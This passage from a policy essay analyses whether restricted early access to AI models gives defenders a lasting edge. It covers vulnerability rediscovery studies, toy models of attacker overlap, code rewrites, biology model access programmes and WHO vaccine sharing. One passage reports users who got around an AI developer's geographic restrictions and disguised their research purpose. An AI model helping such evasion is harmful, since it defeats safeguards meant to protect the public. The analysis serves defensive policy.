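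*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a higher rate of rediscovery. Of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities it examined, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had a second, independent discoverer. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but in OpenSSL only two of 57 flaws were rediscovered.

The studies measured different things. RAND started with flaws that their finders had kept secret and counted how many became public within a year. Herr and colleagues counted reports to the software's makers. Many people search the same popular program for flaws, and they sometimes earn a reward for reporting them. The study also counted a match when Google's automatic testing system and an outsider found the same flaw. But it could count a second report only if it came before the flaw became public, so a longer period would probably have produced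 more matches.

Neither study has data on the flaws that attackers find and keep secret. A critic on the blog hboeck objected that RAND could not know how many of the flaws it studied had also been found by other groups without seeing those groups' collections. Herr and colleagues' study has the same problem, because criminals don't report the flaws they find to Google.

Low rates of rediscovery also have more than one explanation. RAND's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) suggest that flaws may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people succeed. Either explanation suggests that a head start spent repairing flaws one at a time would give limited lasting protection, because attackers might never have found most of the repaired flaws and would find others instead.

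### When both sides use similar models

This could change if attackers and defenders search with similar models. Even in 2004, a critic told Rescorla that, in his long experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may well be more alike than two human experts. They could look at the same files first and recognise the same kinds of mistake.

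Suppose that in the pool example, 500 of the flaws are easy for such models to find, and a certain share of each side's finds come from these. Defenders again repair 400 flaws before attackers make 100 finds.

| How both sides search | Attackers' finds that still work, pool of 1,000 | Attackers' finds that still work, pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 99.6 |
| 50% of finds are easy flaws | 60 | 80 |
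| 80% of finds are easy flaws | 46 | 49 |
| All finds are easy flaws | 20 | 20 |
| Both find the flaws in exactly the same order | 0 | 0 |

When there are many flaws, repairs are nearly useless if both sides search at random, but they stop about half of the attackers' finds if 80% of each side's finds are easy ones. The total number of flaws then hardly matters, because attackers mostly search where defenders have already made repairs. But the protection lasts only while attackers search no deeper than defenders did. If both sides find flaws in the same order and attackers make 500 finds instead of 100, the last 100 all work.

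HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes an earlier simulation by economics and policy researchers that also supported automation. In the simulation, rewarding people for better search tools depleted attackers' stock of unknown flaws more efficiently. Herr and colleagues noted that the researchers had published no formal paper on their methods.

The public figures from 2026 give only indirect evidence of overlap. One example is dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses. According to a Hacker News comment that apparently quotes OpenAI, OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified the weaknesses behind four of six flaws that the maintainers later fixed. That would be far more overlap than in the 2017 studies, but this is a second-hand report about one program, and the comment doesn't say who found the six flaws.

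Other evidence points to less overlap. When the professional testers checked Anthropic's open-source scanner, about 11% of the real findings were already known or repeated. That is close to the rate Herr and colleagues found, but it compares the model with everyone who had searched before rather than with another model. GPT-6 Cyber's new finds in Firefox are harder to interpret because some of the earlier AI testing used weaker models. The new finds may show that a better model searches deeper, rather than that equal models find different things.

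The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they can't show how often an attacker would find the same flaw. They might show that the model repeatedly finds a limited set of flaws, which would help defenders. But VulnCheck had counted only two duplicates in September, so much of the increase by November probably came from Anthropic sorting through old entries.

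A better test would have two teams search the same program separately and compare their lists, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If each team finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the estimate is 100 × 100 / 50, or 200 flaws. This assumes the searches are independent, but two teams using similar models could share 50 finds even in a program with 100,000 flaws. This error hardly matters during the head start if attackers also use a similar model, but it matters once they get a better one, because the flaws both teams missed are still there.

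### Why more searching can help attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a comparison with a front line to explain its finding that attackers gain first and defenders later. An army with few soldiers leaves gaps, and if both armies grow a little, the attacker can push a larger force through a gap. But the front has a limited length, so a defender with enough soldiers eventually covers it all. Similarly, two sides that search a program only a little will mostly find different flaws, which leaves attackers with many that still work. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers have few left to use.

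In the earlier example of two equally matched sides searching at random, attackers did best when each side had found half of the flaws. With 1,000 flaws, that gives attackers 250 they can use. If defenders have already found 400 and both sides then find flaws at the same rate, attackers have at most 90 usable flaws. But with 100,000 flaws, the same head start lowers the attackers' maximum only from 25,000 to 24,800.

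Garfinkel and Dafoe warn that the later advantage for defenders doesn't appear in every kind of conflict. For example, a warship probably can't launch enough missiles to block every path to it, because the missiles would get in one another's way. Software is more promising for defenders because a fixed program has a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence would be decisively favoured if tools let defenders find the large majority of flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones. They add that automated tools might also help defenders by leading both sides to find more of the same flaws.

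However, the model assumes programmers add no new flaws and the contest has only one round. In reality, attackers can use a flaw for months before defenders discover it. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, but most of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers have not yet led to a patch. If defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them, they may stay in the phase that favours attackers however good their AI becomes.

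### The next model, and the one after it

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders". A single head start is unlikely to give them one, since each new model may find flaws that the last one couldn't. But defenders could have a head start with each model.

Suppose each new model makes it possible to find another 500 flaws, including any in new code. Defenders get the model first and repair some share of all the flaws it can find before attackers get an equally capable one. The table shows how many flaws remain each time attackers catch up.

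| Defenders' repairs | Left after first model | Left after second | Left after third | Left in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% each time | 100 | 120 | 124 | 125 |
| 12% each time | 440 | 827 | 1,168 | 3,667 |
| 80% the first time, then none | 100 | 600 | 1,100 | Keeps growing |

If defenders repair 80% of the flaws each time, attackers always have some left to exploit, but never many more than they started with. At 12%, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports that had led to a patch, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows for years. If defenders lose access after the first model, most of their advantage disappears with the second. Defenders could therefore have a permanent advantage only if they keep getting the newest model first and keep up with the repairs. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind, defenders won't have much time to do either.

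Defenders could also reduce the number of new flaws by checking code before they release it, as Anthropic says many partners do with Mythos Preview. A flaw caught at that stage needs no patch for hospitals to install or attackers to study. The OpenBSD study gives a rough idea of how much new code matters, since 53 of its 140 flaws arrived with code that developers added or changed after the study began. New or changed code in the release after the first one studied also had about four times as many reported flaws per million lines as the old code, although this may be because that release's new security features attracted more scrutiny.

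Old code can stay in use for a long time. At the end of the OpenBSD study, 61% of the lines had not changed since it began. A repair made to such code during a head start could protect people for many years.

### Rewriting old code

Repairing flaws one by one does little if there are 100,000 of them, but defenders can remove some without finding them first. Much old software is written in C or C++, languages that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory it has already given up. Attackers can often use such mistakes to take control of the machine. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of them. Anthropic lists rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages among the defensive uses of models like Mythos Preview.

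Suppose memory errors make up 60% of a program's flaws, and a rewrite removes them all but adds 100 flaws of other kinds. A program that starts with 1,000 flaws would have 500 after the rewrite, slightly fewer than the 600 left after 400 ordinary repairs. A program that starts with 100,000 would have 40,100 after the rewrite, compared with 99,600 after 400 repairs. Rewriting therefore helps most when a program has so many flaws that ordinary repairs make little difference. It also removes memory errors that only a future model could have found.

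The share of security bugs caused by memory errors varies between programs. In *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, Collicutt made a small, informal count and found that most of OpenBSD's security bugs had other causes. The share due to memory errors was less than half of what Microsoft and Mozilla had found in their own software. A safer language also doesn't stop a program from skipping a password check or accepting a forged certificate. It might not have helped much with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw either, because a program often stops running when it detects an impossible operation, and stopping a firewall still causes an outage.

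A rewrite also replaces code that people have inspected for decades with code that nobody has used yet. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did, even though OpenBSD and Firefox as a whole have improved. The new version may change some rarely seen behavior that other programs depend on, and finding such changes takes time. Few teams could rewrite and test an operating system in the roughly five months that defenders had before GLM-5.3. Teams could start with the parts that handle data from strangers, such as the code that opens images or reads network messages, and continue after the head start ends.

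## Biology, where the defence is not a software patch

Once a team has rewritten a program in Rust, anyone can copy the new version at almost no cost. A vaccine design is just as easy to copy, but it protects nobody until someone has manufactured and injected the doses. Developers nevertheless restrict biological capabilities much as they restrict hacking skills, and they started earlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company first put a model, ChatGPT agent, in its High category for biology in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Glasswing.

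In biology, good and bad uses are as hard to tell apart as in software. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone who asks a model about a toxin may want to treat a disease or to hurt people, and the first few questions could look the same in either case.

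### From a design to a dose

AI has become good at designing molecules, which is the first step. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body or on a virus, and researchers call a protein designed to do this a binder. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that across 12 targets, nearly 50% of Mythos 5.1's designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory that wants ten working binders would have to make and test about 20 designs instead of 67 to 100.

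A working binder needs much more testing before it can become a medicine. Researchers test it in cells and animals, then in a few people to see whether it is safe. They try it on a larger group to find the right dose, and finally run phase 3 trials, often with thousands of people, to see whether it works. If a regulator approves the product, a manufacturer has to make it in quantity and health services have to deliver it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the time from choosing a biological target to approval in the United States at roughly 10 to 15 years.

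Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them before the first human trial. If a model halves those four years, the total falls by only one-sixth, to ten years. OpenAI argues that early gains count for more than this, because researchers who choose better targets have fewer failures later. That may be right, but Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported in April 2026 that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, who expects real laboratory work to remain the final test for some time.

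Attackers, unlike defenders, don't need trials or regulatory approval. But both have to work with physical materials, so a model's advice helps an attacker less than a working exploit helps a hacker.

### What an unvaccinated person gains

A vaccine is only partly a public good. Any number of manufacturers can use the knowledge of how to make it, unless patents or trade secrets stop them, but each dose can go to only one person. Vaccinated people are also less likely to infect others, which helps people who never get a dose.

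A standard model of epidemics shows how large that help can be. Suppose each infected person would infect R others if nobody were immune, and a share s of the population is not immune when the outbreak starts. The share a of those people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

a = 1 − e^(−R × s × a)

If R is 2 and nobody is immune, 80% of people catch the disease. Suppose half the population are insiders, all of whom get a vaccine that fully protects 80% of recipients and does nothing for the rest. That makes 40% of the population immune. If insiders and outsiders mix freely, the outsiders' risk falls from 80% to 31%, even though none of them are vaccinated. If the outsiders live in another country and mix only with one another, their risk is still 80% once the disease arrives.

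Spillover therefore works differently for vaccines than for software patches. A Windows patch works as well in Kenya as in California, but the owner has to install it. An unvaccinated person benefits from the neighbours' vaccinations without doing anything, but gains little from vaccinations on another continent. Displacement is less of a concern in a natural outbreak, since vaccinating one group doesn't send more infections to another. But outsiders suffer when insiders buy up the supply. At the end of 2021, a year after rich countries started vaccinating against Covid-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

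### Who can use the restricted models

The public models are stricter about biology than about security. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology requests to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly by letting through ordinary questions about health and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. By contrast, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of the next public version can search for software vulnerabilities, though they can't develop exploits.

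Professional biologists therefore have to join a programme. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser filters. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to American companies in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff.

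OpenAI has a separate programme for organisations that want its ordinary models to refuse less. The form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks whether they have someone in charge of watching for insider threats. They must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their credentials to break the terms and a third party makes a claim, unless they are a government body that can't legally agree to this.

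A big drug company can meet these conditions easily. A small university laboratory in a poor country may be the first to see a new outbreak, yet have no security staff or lawyer to read the contract. Amateurs have even less chance, because OpenAI's biology programmes accept only organisations, whereas Max Justicz joined Daybreak with a driver's licence. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. It also acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

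The companies have done more to reduce the price of access. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense pays for access for teams building defences such as early-warning systems, and is open to qualified teams from any country. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. An ordinary subscription still comes with the filters, though, so a virologist who gets one may not get help with virology.

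Excluded researchers seem to lose more from the filters than from missing the newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public model Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a protein-design test, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a benchmark of laboratory research. These are the developers' own results, and they don't show how much longer a real project takes without the better model. But they suggest that a vetted laboratory could do much of the work with an unfiltered older model.

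Some scientists can't apply for access because of where they live. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off but doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. An honest scientist in a blocked country might also hide their location, but that wouldn't explain why these users disguised their work.

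### Restricting data instead of users

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with several partners in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences. It can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. Anyone can download it, so its developers can't vet users or monitor what they do. Instead, they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and as a result it performs poorly on those viruses.

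This kind of restriction needs no list of approved users and applies equally to a laboratory in Malawi and one at Stanford. But it takes the capability away from people developing vaccines, and someone with the missing data and enough skill could restore it by training the model further. Axios reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on the sensitive biological data developers can use to train models. Such limits would make the capability harder to restore, but somebody would have to decide which scientists get the data.

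The remaining data are still enough for striking results. Park reports on the news site Forkast that in August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published working virus genomes designed with Evo models. These viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors hope to use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a way to control who can use specialised models. This could keep a model more useful than removing data would. But it would be harder to run than OpenAI's programme, because many of these models come from university groups, which have no department for checking applicants and usually want others to build on their work.

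### The WHO's rule for sharing pathogens and vaccines

In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which includes a rule for dividing scarce vaccines. Countries are to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens as soon as they find them. Manufacturers that join the system sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them. They donate at least 10% of production and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. The WHO distributes these products according to health risk and need.

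If the participating factories made a billion doses, the WHO would get up to 200 million, at least half of them free. Because its share comes out of current production, poor countries wouldn't have to wait until rich countries' orders were filled. The rule combines reciprocity with need. Countries as a group earn a share by supplying pathogens, but the country that supplied a particular sample has no special claim to the doses. An AI developer could similarly reserve 20% of its scanning capacity for software that poorer countries depend on and let an outside body choose the programs.

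The epidemic model gives a rough idea of what a 20% share is worth. Suppose two countries of equal size don't mix, and there are enough doses for half their combined population. All the doses arrive before the outbreak, and the disease and vaccine are the same as before.

| Share of doses that goes to the second country | People infected in the first country | People infected in the second country |
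|---|---|---|
| None | No large outbreak | 80% |
| 20% | No large outbreak | 57% |
| 35% | No large outbreak | 39% |
| 50% | 19% | 19% |

The first country loses almost nothing here by giving away a fifth of the doses, because it still has enough immune people to stop the disease spreading. In a real pandemic, doses arrive gradually while people are already falling ill, so giving up early ones would mean more deaths at home. This makes the 20% share harder to honour than it appears from the table.

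The system isn't in force because countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish an annex with the detailed rules. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that they missed their deadline of May 2026. In July they failed again to reach consensus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* says that developed countries want to let companies and researchers use the sequences anonymously. A company could then develop a vaccine from a sequence Indonesia shared and owe nothing, because nobody would know it had used the system. Requiring users to register would fix this, though it could also slow scientists in the first days of an outbreak. The positions are roughly the reverse of those in AI, where companies in a rich country insist on knowing their users.

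In September, countries were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped lead the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The new target for finalizing the annex is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Even then, 60 countries have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

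### How long a useful head start would be

The table shows how long various defences take, for comparison with the roughly five months that software defenders had before GLM-5.3.

| Defence | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows update on managed devices | 7 days | From release until Microsoft has offered it to 90% of devices |
| Repair of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit | 87 days | Median time for owners to fix them |
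| Vaccine, as a goal | 100 days | From recognising a new threat to a vaccine ready for emergency use |
| First widely authorised Covid-19 vaccine | About 11 months | From the published virus sequence to British authorisation |
| New drug in the United States | 10 to 15 years | From choosing a target to approval |

Five months is enough for many software repairs, but it would have been less than half the time the Covid-19 vaccine needed, and that vaccine built on years of earlier research. The 100-day goal comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund to which OpenAI has given access to GPT-Rosalind. Even if CEPI meets it, manufacturing and delivering billions of doses will take longer. Software defenders can also look for flaws before anyone attacks. Vaccine developers don't know which disease is coming, so they can prepare for a whole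 family of viruses but can't finish a vaccine in advance.

Better screening of DNA orders is a more realistic use of a few months. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first members of Rosalind Biodefense, builds software that checks whether these orders are dangerous. The software is easy to copy, so this defence spreads much as a patch does. It also has the weakest-link problem, because a customer rejected by one company can try another that checks less carefully.

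The length of a biological head start is less clear. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, but an attacker who downloads one still needs a laboratory and practical skill. Defenders may therefore have more time between a capable model's release and an attack than they do in software.

The case for giving a few organisations access first is weaker in biology, since Moderna can't copy doses the way Microsoft copies a patch. A poor country needs factories or a reserved share of someone else's production, and nurses to give the injections. Small water utilities also need more than a login, but the shortage of resources is worse in biology. Sharing results instead of the model is still a good idea, because a company can publish a vaccine design without giving anyone access to GPT-Rosalind. Vaccinating some people early also doesn't put those who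 wait in extra danger, whereas releasing a software patch can endanger people who are slow to install it.

The case for withholding the most dangerous biological capabilities is stronger, but less because withholding them gives defenders time. A six-month delay that ends before a vaccine exists may only postpone the harm. Keeping some attackers from ever getting the capability is more valuable. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups, this achieved little in the first year but the most over five years.

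The risk from adding users is also harder to estimate. In the earlier calculation, the 51st user added about $950,000 of expected cost when a leak cost $1 billion. If a biological leak cost $100 billion, the same user would add $95 million, far more than the $10 million benefit of adding even a maintainer of shared software. If only one leak in 100 led to a disaster of that size, the expected cost would fall back to $950,000. Nobody has a good estimate of that fraction.
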